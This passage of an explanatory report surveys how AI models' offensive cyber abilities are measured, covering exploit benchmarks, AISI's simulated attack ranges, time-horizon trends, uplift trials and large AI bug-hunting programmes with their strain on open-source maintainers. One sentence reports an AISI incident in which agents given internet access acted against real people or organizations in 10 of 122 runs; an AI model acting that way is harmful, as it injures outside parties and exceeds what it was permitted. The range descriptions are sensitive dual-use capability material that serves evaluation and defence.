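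The card also reports progress on ExploitGym, which now has 869 tasks. Anthropic had each model judge whether its own exploits used the intended flaw. This is a weaker check than using judges from two companies, so these results are not directly comparable with the original 157.

Anthropic has since released a successor (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026), so the September scores are for the previous version.

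### Forescout's test of 50 models

Forescout, a cybersecurity company, has repeated a broader test of commercial, open-source and underground models. Infosecurity Magazine's *Commercial AI Models Show Rapid Gains in Vulnerability Research* (2026) reports that a year earlier, 55 percent of the models failed basic vulnerability research and 93 percent failed to develop an exploit. All 50 models that Forescout tested in 2026 completed the research tasks, and half could produce a working exploit on their own.

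This result comes from Forescout, which sells protection against the attacks it describes. Its tasks seem to have been much easier than those in the academic benchmarks. Forescout ranked Claude Opus 4.6 as one of the two most capable models it tested, yet Opus 4.6 exploited only 15 of ExploitGym's 898 flaws, and none with the protections on. The claim that "half of models can write exploits" therefore means that half could exploit something in Forescout's set, and is weak evidence of what they can do against hardened software.

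The test is more useful for showing how widely basic skill has spread, because the academic benchmarks cover only a handful of models. It also shows how cheap that skill has become. DeepSeek 3.2, an open-source model, completed the basic tasks, and running the full set cost less than $0.70.

Forescout's researchers also used AI to find four previously unknown flaws in OpenNDS, a widely deployed program. Forescout's analysts had missed one of them when they examined the code by hand. The researchers used an agent framework called RAPTOR with their own additions, so the result measures the models and these tools together.

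### What the agent gets for free

ExploitGym, ExploitBench and Anthropic's Firefox test all start from a known flaw, so they imitate attacks on n-days and leave out the search that comes before a zero-day attack.

The tests also do not cover everything an exploit needs before it is ready for use. Lee and Brumley do not test whether an exploit works when the attacker is unsure which version of the software the victim runs, or whether it can avoid security tools and keep access afterwards. Both public benchmarks run V8 on its own, so an exploit that takes over the engine would still have to escape the full browser's sandbox. Wang and colleagues note that their tasks do not include Windows, iOS or Android.

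Anthropic's internal OSS-Fuzz test, named after the Google service that supplies the programs, covers about 830 entry points in 228 open-source projects. The model is told where data enters the program but gets no clue about any flaw. It has to find one and then exploit it. Partial credit is given on a scale from causing a crash to controlling what the program does next.

Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 made at least some progress in 78.7 percent of trials but reached the top grade on only 17 targets, about 2 percent. Opus 5 made progress in 79.4 percent of trials and reached the top grade on four targets.

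## Simulated networks and comparisons with human experts

Cyber ranges test whether a model can carry out the rest of an attack after an exploit has taken over one computer. For example, an attacker who controls the computer in one print shop still has to reach the payment records at head office.

### Why evaluators built ranges

AISI has tested models' cyber skills since 2023. It first questioned chatbots, then moved on to capture-the-flag tasks. It later built simulated networks, called ranges, because even the hardest capture-the-flag tasks test skills in isolation. A real attack involves dozens of steps across several machines and can take human experts weeks, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

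In a long operation, small error rates add up. An agent that succeeds at each step 95 percent of the time would finish a 32-step attack in about 19 percent of attempts (0.95³²), assuming the steps are independent and it cannot retry. With 99 percent success at each step, it would finish in about 72 percent. Real agents can go back and try something else, so a range also tests how well they notice failures and recover from them.

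A model can be further behind on ranges than on narrow tasks. In AISI's tests, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, on the narrow tasks, but only matched Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, on the ranges.

### How AISI builds and scores a range

AISI builds its ranges from virtual machines. The Last Ones, its best-known range, represents a small company with about 20 machines in four sections, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. The agent starts with network access and a set of standard security tools. Its goal is to copy sensitive data out of a protected internal database.

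AISI built its early ranges with deliberate weaknesses that together form a route to the goal. Because the designers know the route, they can give credit for partial progress, as ExploitBench does. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the scoring of The Last Ones, which has 32 steps grouped into nine milestones. AISI also reports how many steps each model completes on average, so it can compare models that never finish.

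Each attempt can use up to 100 million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. No model can process that much text at once, so the harness, which is otherwise simple, condenses the earlier part of the record during the attempt.

Evaluators also have to keep the agent inside the simulated network. In July 2026, AISI gave agents internet access for a different security challenge, and in 10 of 122 runs an agent acted against real people or organizations, according to AISI's *Incident Report*.

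### The Last Ones

AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete The Last Ones. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview was still improving as it approached the limit of 100 million tokens, so AISI expects it would have done better with a higher limit.

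AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) reports a second round of tests. A newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview (a version saved later in its development) completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 did so in 3 of 10. Mythos Preview's success rate had doubled without the release of a new model, but with so few attempts, some of the increase could be luck.

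The newer checkpoint also completed Cooling Tower, a range that includes industrial control systems, in 3 of 10 attempts. The earlier version had got stuck in the ordinary office part of that network, so its failure was little evidence about whether it could attack industrial equipment.

These two ranges are easier to attack than most well-run networks. They have no defenders and few defensive tools, and an agent is not penalized for actions that would set off alarms. The agent also starts with access that a real attacker would have to gain first. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks on its own once it had access, but that the test could not show how it would do against well-defended ones.

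### Zero Energy

AISI then spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy, a harder range that simulates a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the security company SpecterOps helped build it and the NCSC helped review its security design. The network has separate corporate, management and research parts. Its protections include a dedicated workstation for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and automated monitoring for malicious activity. AISI tells the agent to gain administrative control of the research part and gives it no other guidance.

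AISI planted no route to the goal. Its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes the aim as testing whether a model can discover and exploit a path by itself. Success is more impressive without a planted route, but failure is harder to interpret, because the designers cannot be sure a way in exists until someone gets in.

*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) reports AISI's first tests on the range. The two OpenAI models broke in on every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, no security team responded to the attack, and a setup error gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended.

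| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

An unrelated technical fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. Some coverage compared those five hours with the five months AISI spent building the range. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that this compares passing a test with building one. The comparison does not show how long a skilled human attacker would need.

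GPT-5.6 Sol had earlier achieved the best result on The Last Ones, ahead of Claude Mythos 5, so its failure on Zero Energy suggests that the new range is much harder. AISI cannot say exactly how much harder, and it accepts that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different instructions.

AISI also found it striking that the two Astra models formed hypotheses about the protected systems, ran experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. It had not seen this in its earlier ranges, where a model could get further by applying known techniques.

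### How much the limits matter

AISI had meant the models in Zero Energy to break in from outside, but the setup error let them reach internal services without first taking over the company's outward-facing machines. The models still had no passwords or accounts. AISI treats the runs as if an attacker already had a foothold, which makes Zero Energy more like The Last Ones than planned. The result is good evidence of how well the models can move through a better-protected network, but only weak evidence of whether they can get into one. The next version will test the two starting points separately.

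The lack of a security team is probably the most important limit on predicting what would happen in a real company. Automatic protection was running, but nobody was there to investigate an alert, disconnect a machine or change a password. In a median run of more than 15 hours, a competent team would have had many chances to do so. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI models' security risks, reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100 percent on individual challenges in simulated network attacks but only 52 percent on those in evasion. GPT-5.6 Sol, which could not solve Zero Energy, scored 94 and 51 percent, so GPT-6 Astra was hardly any better at evasion.

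Some technical choices also made Zero Energy easier. AISI turned off a set of Windows protections, including one for stored login details, because they did not work well in the simulation. The machines had only the patches available before September 2026, although AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra in November. But the models had no internet access, so they could not look up flaws published in the meantime.

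The range is small, with no cloud services and no real users. This gave the models fewer possible ways in, but also less to search and understand. Most organizations now rely on cloud services to manage accounts, so results on Zero Energy, whether success or failure, would not apply directly to them.

Other limits suggest the models could do more than they showed. AISI did not use the best possible harness or an unlimited budget, and no human expert guided the agents. It therefore calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling". That is fair for this network, but the models might do worse against a defended one.

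AISI says the results support OpenAI's decision to rate the models "Critical", its highest level of cyber risk. Under OpenAI's definition, a model reaches that level if it can develop working zero-day exploits for many well-protected critical systems without human help. It also reaches that level if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target from start to finish, given only a general goal. Zero Energy is mainly relevant to the second criterion.

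Whether the result meets that definition depends on what counts as hardened. Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra's abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets", yet it solved Zero Energy 11 times. The two findings are compatible if Irregular's hardest targets had stronger protection than AISI's range. Without a shared standard for "hardened", two evaluators can appear to disagree about the same model even if both tested it competently.

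A range with active defence would help settle this. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) describes one in which one AI agent attacks while another defends. The attacker gets the address of an entry point but no network map or passwords for the machines inside. This test is much cheaper to repeat than one with a human security team, but the score depends on the quality of the defending agent as well as the attacker.

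### From expert hours to a time horizon

Evaluators also compare models with people to make scores easier to understand. One way is to grade tasks by how much experience a person would need to complete them. AISI reports that models progressed from apprentice-level tasks (less than a year's experience) in 2023 to completing their first expert-level tasks (typically ten years or more) in 2025.

Kwa, West and colleagues at METR, a research non-profit, introduced a finer measure based on the time people take, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). They timed skilled people on a range of tasks, ran models on the same tasks and looked at how the models' success rate fell as the tasks got longer. A model's 50 percent time horizon is how long skilled people take on tasks that the model completes with a 50 percent success rate.

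Suppose a model succeeds on 94 percent of security tasks that take an expert 4 minutes, 80 percent of those that take 15 minutes, 50 percent of those that take an hour and 20 percent of those that take four hours. A curve through these points gives a 50 percent horizon of one hour and an 80 percent horizon of 15 minutes. The same results give two horizons that differ by a factor of four, so a horizon means little without its success rate.

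The horizon is based on how long tasks take people, not how long they take the model. A model with a one-hour horizon might finish a one-hour task in three minutes. The 15.4 hours that GPT-6.2 Astra took on Zero Energy is machine time, so it is not a horizon.

AISI applies the method to its narrow cyber tasks, which involve finding and exploiting weaknesses in self-contained systems. It has timed human experts on more than a third of the tasks and relies on experts' estimates for the rest. It focuses on an 80 percent success rate and allows each model only 2.5 million tokens per task. Under those conditions, it estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes.

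Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm, made a separate estimate with help from ten professional security experts. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, given a budget of two million tokens, had 50 percent horizons of about three hours.

All these groups found that horizons were growing roughly exponentially, so they describe the trend by how long a horizon takes to double.

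| Estimate | Kind of task | Success rate | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kwa and colleagues, March 2025 | Software | 50% | About 7 months since 2019 |
| AISI, November 2025 | Cyber | 50% and 80% | 8 months |
| AISI, February 2026 | Cyber | 80% | 4.7 months since late 2024 |
| Lyptus Research, 2026 | Cyber | 50% | 9.8 months since 2019; 5.7 months since 2024 |
| METR data, as analysed by AISI in May 2026 | Software | 80% | 4.2 months since late 2024 |

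Small differences in doubling time greatly affect growth over a year. A horizon that doubles every 8 months grows 2.8 times in a year, while one that doubles every 4.7 months grows 5.9 times. AISI checked whether its estimate of 4.7 months depended on any single model by leaving out one at a time, and the estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

### When the tasks became too short

In its May 2026 update, AISI found that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had done much better than the trend predicted. Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks, which would take an expert 8 to 12 hours, on every attempt. GPT-5.5 did the same on five of the six, and solved the sixth every time once AISI removed the token limit.

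An increase from Sonnet 4.5's 16 minutes to eight hours is almost five doublings, which would take about 23 months at the February rate. Mythos Preview appeared only about six months after Sonnet 4.5. Sonnet 4.5 may have been somewhat below the trend, but that could hardly explain the whole difference. AISI did not know whether the two models were a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend.

AISI could not answer that with this method, because it had no tasks long enough to show where the models would begin to fail. Without the token limit, the models succeeded so often that AISI could not calculate a horizon. The limit keeps the figures comparable over time, but it makes them understate what the newest models can do, since those models gain most from extra tokens.

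The human completion times are uncertain too, because AISI has only a few timed human attempts at its six longest tasks, and different experts might have been much faster or slower. Models also do well on some tasks that take people a long time and poorly on others that people do quickly. For these reasons, the agreement among several groups on doubling times of months is stronger evidence than any particular horizon.

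The Last Ones, a useful check on the horizons, would take an expert an estimated 20 hours, less than twice as long as AISI's longest narrow task. The newer Mythos Preview solved every long narrow task with 2.5 million tokens, but completed The Last Ones only 6 times out of 10 with up to 40 times as many. The 20-hour estimate could be wrong, but more likely, sustained work across a network is harder for models than a self-contained task of similar length. A long horizon on puzzles therefore doesn't show that a model can carry out an attack of the same length. AISI does not use its ranges to calculate horizons, because in May it had only two.

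Live competitions allow a more direct comparison. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (2025) describes a contest in March 2025 in which four AI agents competed with 8,129 registered human teams. The best agent finished in the top 10 percent, but more than half of the human teams solved nothing. Among the teams that solved at least one challenge, the agent was in the top 21 percent. An agent's time horizon also depends on which people it is compared with. The researchers based theirs on the solving times of the top 1 percent of teams, and using slower teams would have given the same agent a longer horizon.

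### Trials of people with and without a model

Cyber ranges and time horizons measure what a model does alone, not uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with a model than without it. Zorz notes that AISI did not measure how much the Astra models could help a human attacker on Zero Energy.

The best way to measure uplift is a controlled trial, in which researchers randomly assign people to work with or without a model, give both groups the same task and compare the results. Researchers have published few good trials on finding or exploiting flaws.

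Meta ran one of the few such studies with published results, using its Llama 3 405B model. *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024) describes the study, which had 62 volunteers, half of them experienced in attacking systems. They first tried a hacking exercise with ordinary internet access, then a different one with the model as well. Each exercise had four phases and a one-hour limit.

The novices completed 39 phases with the model and 32 without it, an increase of 22 percent, or about a quarter of a phase per person. None of the novices completed all four phases in either exercise. The experts completed 6 percent fewer phases with the model.

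Neither difference was statistically significant. The p-value for novices was 0.34, which means that a difference at least this large would occur about a third of the time if the model had no effect. The p-value for experts was 0.75. The results are therefore compatible with a modest benefit to novices, no benefit, or even some harm.

Even larger differences would have been hard to attribute to the model, because everyone used it in the second exercise. Practice could have improved their results, and tiredness could have worsened them. The second exercise may also have been slightly easier or harder than the first. Randomly assigning people to separate groups would avoid these problems but requires many participants. A trial would need about 80 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in the completion rate from 20 to 40 percent.

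The result is also out of date, because participants in 2024 asked a chatbot questions, while current models can work through a network themselves for many hours. A novice using GPT-6.2 Astra without safeguards might need to do little more than state the goal, at least in a range like Zero Energy. A new trial would be more informative if it kept the safeguards on, gave people days instead of an hour, and used a defended network or software whose flaws nobody had pointed out.

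Partial scores like ExploitBench's suggest that a model could help a skilled person finish an attack, but only such a trial would measure how much. A model with a high score may add little for someone who already has good tools, and people may fail to recognise a correct suggestion or waste days on a wrong one. The comparison between novices and experts matters most for policy, because a model that mainly helps novices increases the number of possible attackers, while one that mainly helps experts makes existing attackers faster.

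Defenders need the same kind of evidence. *Helpful or Harmful?* (2026) sets out a controlled study of people repairing vulnerabilities with a model's help. The researchers expect participants to work faster with the model and find it helpful, but to produce less secure repairs. They cite earlier studies in which people who used AI assistants tended to write less secure code and feel more confident about it. A test that scores only the model's own patches would miss this overconfidence.

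## Searches for unknown flaws in software people use

When a model searches the current version of a program, nobody knows in advance which flaws are there, so its findings can't be checked against a list of old bugs like CyberGym's. The nearest substitute is the judgement of the program's maintainers, the people who look after its code, and a finding counts once they agree that it is a real vulnerability. MobileCybench's 23 new flaws were a by-product of building and running a test, but several projects since 2024 have looked for unknown flaws to get them fixed.

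The results of these searches are easy to misread because a finding passes through several stages. A model first produces a candidate, which may be wrong. Someone checks it and reports it to the maintainers, who may reject it, accept it but not fix it, or write a patch. In the largest public programme, candidates outnumber patches by about sixty to one.

### DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

For its AI Cyber Challenge, which ran from 2023 to 2025, DARPA planted flaws in real open-source software so that it had known flaws to score against. Seven finalist teams built systems that combined language models with older methods to find and repair flaws in C and Java projects. In the final, the systems worked for about 143 hours without human help, according to *SoK* (2026), a research review of the contest.

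DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that, in the final, the systems together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86 percent) and patched 43 (68 percent). At the semifinal a year earlier, the figures were 37 and 25 percent. DARPA first said there were 70 planted flaws and later corrected the number, so some accounts of the final give lower percentages.

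The systems also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted, 12 in Java code and 6 in C. Maintainers had independently found and patched one of the C flaws. The teams supplied 11 patches for real flaws. All 11 were for Java code, and three came without an input that triggered the flaw, according to the slides in DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*. DARPA was still disclosing the 18 flaws to maintainers when it announced the results, so maintainers may have accepted fewer than the 11 patches the systems wrote.

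DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per successful task. A task could be proving a flaw, patching it, judging someone else's bug report, or a combination of these. The teams spent $359,000 on computing and models in the final, or about $5,000 for each of the 72 distinct flaws they found. The $152 figure is much lower, probably because it counts each team's success separately, even when several teams found the same flaw. Neither figure includes the cost of the two years engineers spent building the systems.

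After the final, DARPA offered the teams up to $1.4 million more to use their systems on important open-source software and work with its maintainers. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the teams had found 83 vulnerabilities by the time the scheme ended in March 2026. If DARPA paid out the whole sum, it paid about $17,000 per vulnerability.

### Google's Big Sleep

Big Sleep is an AI agent that Google DeepMind developed with Project Zero, Google's team of vulnerability researchers. The first flaw it found in real software was in SQLite, a widely used database program. Project Zero reported the flaw in early October 2024 to SQLite's developers, who fixed it the same day (Google Project Zero, 2024).

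In August 2025, Google announced that Big Sleep had found and reported 20 flaws in open-source software, mostly in programs such as FFmpeg and the image editor ImageMagick. Google withheld the details because maintainers had not yet fixed the flaws, so outsiders could not judge how serious they were, according to Ammon News' *Google says its AI-based bug hunter found 20 security vulnerabilities*. Google did not say how many of the 20 reports the maintainers had confirmed.

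Another SQLite flaw was more urgent because attackers already knew about it. Google's *A summer of security* credits Big Sleep and the company's threat intelligence team with finding it before anyone could use it in an attack. Techzine reports that the team had seen signs that someone was preparing to exploit SQLite but could not identify the flaw. Google refused to explain how the agent had stopped the attack, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Says AI Agent Thwarted Exploitation of Critical Vulnerability*. This discovery is weaker evidence than the October 2024 one of what Big Sleep can find alone, because knowing which program to search is a large advantage.

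### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic's searches are much larger. The company reported that its model Claude Opus 4.6 found serious flaws early in 2026 in code that people had fuzzed for years, including some that had gone unnoticed for decades. On 7 April it launched Project Glasswing, which gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected organizations instead of the public. Anthropic (2026) named Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation among the partners, and wrote that the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

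Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by late May, about 50 partners had found more than ten thousand flaws of high or critical severity, mostly in their own software. Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Reuters later gave a total of more than 100,000 vulnerabilities between April and July, according to BriefTea's summary, *Anthropic expands AI program for security teams to find software flaws*. Outsiders can check little of this, because companies often repair their own products without announcing each flaw. Mozilla is an exception, reporting that it found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview.

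For open-source software, Anthropic publishes a count at each stage. These are the figures for 2 November 2026, covering Mythos Preview and other Claude models.

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Candidates the models produced | 37,966 |
| Candidates that outside security firms reviewed | 6,376 |
| Findings those firms judged to be real | 6,009 |
| Reports Anthropic or the firms sent after review | 1,862 |
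| Reports Anthropic sent without that review | 3,225 |
| Reports to which maintainers responded | 3,635 |
| Flaws that maintainers patched | 629 |

Anthropic and the firms had reported 5,087 findings in 680 projects, and maintainers had patched about 12 percent of those findings. The table doesn't show how many findings maintainers accepted as vulnerabilities. A response may be a rejection, and it was firms engaged by Anthropic that judged the 6,009 findings to be "real". Patches are the closest measure of acceptance, and Anthropic calls them a more reliable one, though they lag behind.

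The firms judged 94.2 percent of the findings they reviewed to be real, but they reviewed only about a sixth of the candidates. Anthropic prioritizes findings that look serious, so the rate may not hold for the rest. The findings they counted as real also include flaws that someone else had already reported and flaws that maintainers are unlikely to fix, for example because ordinary use of the program never reaches the faulty code.

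### A dispute over the totals

VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, reads the same figures as a failure. Its *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 217 fixes and 442 entries credited to Anthropic in the CVE catalogue, the standard public list of vulnerabilities. Those entries make up about 0.5 percent of the year's total.

The lower number of fixes counts only the 217 findings that Anthropic marks as "fixed" in its public ledger, but maintainers have released patches for 629, some without ever answering the report, according to KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026). KIberblick is a German site that runs its own small AI bug search. The larger figure better indicates whether the software has been repaired.

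Anthropic's *About this dashboard* defines a duplicate as a finding that turned out to be the same bug as another of the company's own findings. Duplicates rose from 2 in early September to more than 1,600 in November. VulnCheck also seems to misread this rise as a sign that other people had found the flaws while Anthropic delayed reporting them. Anthropic had already reported many of the duplicates, though, so some maintainers must have spent time on the same flaw twice.

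Timing explains part of the low share of fixes. VulnCheck counted 2,736 entries in the ledger on 8 September and 7,349 on 2 November, so many maintainers had received their reports only weeks earlier. But the share was also low in May, when maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported. The company cited the short time since disclosure and an overloaded security system.

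### Missed flaws, human help and exploitability

Even an accurate count of fixed flaws does not show how many the model missed. DARPA's finalists missed nine planted flaws, but nobody knows how many real ones they missed in the same code. If two searches are independent, their overlap allows a rough estimate. Suppose one search finds 40 flaws in a program, another finds 30, and 20 appear in both. The second search found half of the first search's flaws, so it probably found about half of all the flaws, which suggests a total of 60, with about 10 missed by both. But AI systems with similar training are likely to find and miss the same flaws, which would make the estimate too low.

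The counts also mix the model's work with people's. DARPA's rules barred people from helping during the final, but people had spent two years working on the systems. Glasswing partners know their own code and can direct the model to the code's weak points. For open-source software, Anthropic relies on six outside firms to reproduce findings, assess them and write reports. None of these programmes has published a comparison with the same people working for the same time without the model, so their counts do not measure uplift.

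Many real flaws would be of little use to an attacker, and even Claude Mythos 5.1 seldom gained full control in Anthropic's internal OSS-Fuzz test. But a few of the new findings are clearly exploitable. Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, a cryptography library on billions of devices, and wrote an exploit that could forge certificates. An attacker could use forged certificates to run a convincing copy of a bank's website. The maintainers have since patched the flaw.

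Models also tend to overrate severity. Outside firms and Anthropic's own staff assessed 1,752 open-source findings that Mythos Preview had rated high or critical, and agreed with that rating for 62.4 percent. VulnCheck found that attackers have exploited only two of the 442 catalogued flaws. This is limited evidence about severity, because a defensive programme aims to have fixes installed before anyone attacks, and the catalogue leaves out most of the findings that remain secret.

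### The load on maintainers

Each report takes time to check, whether or not it is correct. Christopher Robinson, technology chief of the Open Source Security Foundation, estimated that a popular project used to get two or three reports a week, and that some now get hundreds at once. He said in Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026) that one report can take a maintainer two to eight unpaid hours.

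The best-documented case is curl, a data-transfer program that its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, thinks may have thirty billion installations. In September 2025, the project received three or four reports a week. Stenberg (2025) writes in *From suspicion to published curl CVE* that seven experienced maintainers assessed them and that only a small fraction were valid. Many came from people who had pasted in flaws that a chatbot had made up. According to LWN, a Linux news site, the project stopped paying rewards for reports in January 2026 because it received so many of these made-up ones.

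Then the reports got better and more frequent. By spring, the number had doubled again and about 15 to 16 percent described confirmed vulnerabilities, according to a summary of Stenberg's views in daily.dev's *High-Quality Chaos*. Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*, reported that about ten arrived each day for several days in October. At Robinson's rate, ten reports take 20 to 80 hours to check. The same week, Stenberg had to update his website because of the October 2026 PHP flaws.

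In *ignore the slop*, Stenberg (2026) writes that invented reports have almost disappeared since the spring and that AI-assisted reports are now usually accurate, though much too wordy. Many describe ordinary bugs, or mistakes that an attacker could not use. These reports may still be useful, but maintainers have to do most of the work of assessing them before they can tell that they don't describe vulnerabilities. Accurate reports can therefore be more tiring than nonsense, which maintainers can dismiss quickly.

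Maintainers of the Linux kernel and of HAProxy, which distributes web traffic among servers, say AI-generated security reports have become more credible. According to samsen-knowledge's *AI-generated security reports have shifted from spam to credible flood*, reports rose from two or three a week to between five and ten a day by April 2026, and people using different AI tools often found the same flaw. But Google paused its rewards for finding flaws in open-source software because of automated submissions, "the vast majority of which are not valid", in Google's words as quoted by ITPro.

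### Proofs, patches and money

One remedy is to require proof that a computer can check, such as an input that triggers the flaw. A maintainer can run the input in minutes instead of spending an afternoon reading an argument that the flaw exists. But a crash does not establish whether the flaw matters, as curl's experience with OSS Scanner shows.

Anthropic launched OSS Scanner in October 2026 because its reviewers could not keep up with the possible flaws its models were finding. By then the models had produced more than 29,000 candidate flaws and people had reviewed about 6,000, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). Projects that sign up get free scan results that no person has reviewed. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* recommends the service for projects that can already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws.

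One of curl's maintainers signed the project up, and on 5 November a single automated email arrived with 45 claimed vulnerabilities and 23 ordinary bugs. *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) reports that each claimed vulnerability came with a reproducer (a way to trigger the flaw) and many came with a suggested patch. The scanner had rated 44 of the 45 as low severity and one as medium. Four days later, VulnCheck counted 34 claimed vulnerabilities that curl had made public. Of these, the maintainers had decided that 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were low-severity vulnerabilities, and they had not yet assessed the other nine.

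Curl's maintainers accepted 24 percent of the 25 reports they had decided on, compared with the 94.2 percent that Anthropic's outside firms accepted. The rates differ partly because the firms ask whether a bug is real, while curl's maintainers ask whether it endangers curl's users. Also, nobody had reviewed the scanner's reports beforehand, and most of them concerned minor flaws. The acceptance rate can still be low after human review. In May, curl received five "confirmed" findings from Mythos Preview, and after hours of checking, the maintainers accepted one, which they rated low severity.

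Checking findings more carefully before reporting them is slower but seems to help. KIberblick says it verifies each finding from its own search and sends maintainers evidence they can reproduce. It has reported 120 flaws in 15 projects, and maintainers have fixed 80 percent of them. This is only modest evidence for careful checking, because the sample is small and covers only KIberblick's own work in projects it chose.

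Suggested patches save maintainers some work, but maintainers still have to review them because some are faulty, as *CyberGym-E2E* showed. Patching is fastest when the finder owns the code, because owners have paid staff and don't need to persuade a stranger that the problem is real. Companies used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities within three weeks of the launch of a tool for scanning their own code, and Anthropic has fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026).

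Open-source projects have begun to receive more funding, much of it in kind. In August 2026, Anthropic put $35 million in credits for its models into a fund for organizations that help maintainers. The grants cover patching, automated scanning and designs that prevent whole classes of flaw, TNW (2026) reports. Credits can cover the drafting of a patch, but they can't compensate volunteers for the time they spend reviewing it.

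Shared staff would address that shortage more directly. According to *Policy Pulse* (2026), about 20 organizations, including Google, Microsoft and Anthropic, launched Akrites on 25 June. It is a joint response team for critical open-source projects, and it uses a single disclosure process. GOLD EAGLE, the federal clearinghouse, is also meant to reduce duplicate reports.

### Private disclosure at this volume

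At curl, coordinated disclosure traditionally began with a report to a private tracker that only the security team and the reporter could read. If the team accepted the report, it worked with the reporter to work out what triggered the flaw and what harm it could do, agreed on a severity and drafted a patch. Unless the flaw was serious, the team waited for a convenient release to announce it.

The finder usually sets a deadline for publishing the details so that the maker cannot ignore the report. By convention, the deadline is 90 days after the discovery. If the maker releases a patch sooner, the finder publishes the details about 45 days after the patch, so that users have time to install it.

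This arrangement assumes that a maker can fix flaws in its software faster than finders report them. In May, Anthropic found that a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked the company to report more slowly. At that pace, a project that received reports of ten serious flaws at once and fixed them one after another would need 20 weeks (140 days), which is longer than a 90-day deadline allows. Slower reporting would ease the load on maintainers, but users would keep running software with flaws that its makers had not been told about. Anthropic has confirmed many flaws that it has not yet reported, for lack of capacity.

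Secrecy also makes the finder's claims hard to check. Anthropic partly addresses this by publishing a hash for each finding, a short code computed from its details. When the details are published, anyone can recompute the hash and see whether the company has changed them. Until then, outsiders still cannot tell whether the flaw is real.

For flaws that Anthropic reports from 1 January 2027, its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* shortens the target deadlines to 30 days for high and critical severity and 45 days for the rest. A maintainer who is making progress can ask for 14 more days. If attackers are already using the flaw, the target is seven days. The company also commits to agreeing on a sustainable pace with a project before sending it large numbers of reports, and generally to waiting 30 days after a patch before publishing full technical details.

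Whether shorter deadlines make users safer depends on how soon someone else would find the same flaw. If rediscovery is rare, publishing details before a fix mainly helps attackers. RAND's estimate of how long zero-day exploits stayed useful, made before models could find such flaws, suggests that rediscovery used to be slow. Duplicate reports to Linux and HAProxy suggest that it is now much faster, at least for flaws that current models find easily. Stenberg thinks someone else would probably have found the same 45 problems in curl if the project had not asked for Anthropic's scan.

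His project has gone further than shortening the deadline. Since 26 October 2026, curl has asked people to report low- and medium-severity flaws in public from the start, and keeps only high and critical ones private. Stenberg (2026) writes in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* that more than 90 percent of the reports in recent years fell below high severity. Anyone can now see what others have already submitted, help assess a report, or write the patch. Attackers can also read these reports before a fix exists, so the policy depends on judging severity correctly at the start.

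## Attacks observed outside the laboratory

Curl handles minor flaws in public on the assumption that attackers will rarely exploit them before a fix is ready. Reports of real attacks are the best way to test assumptions like this and to learn whether attackers are using the skills that benchmarks measure. But nobody sees every attack, and few observers can tell whether an attacker used AI.

### What each kind of report can detect

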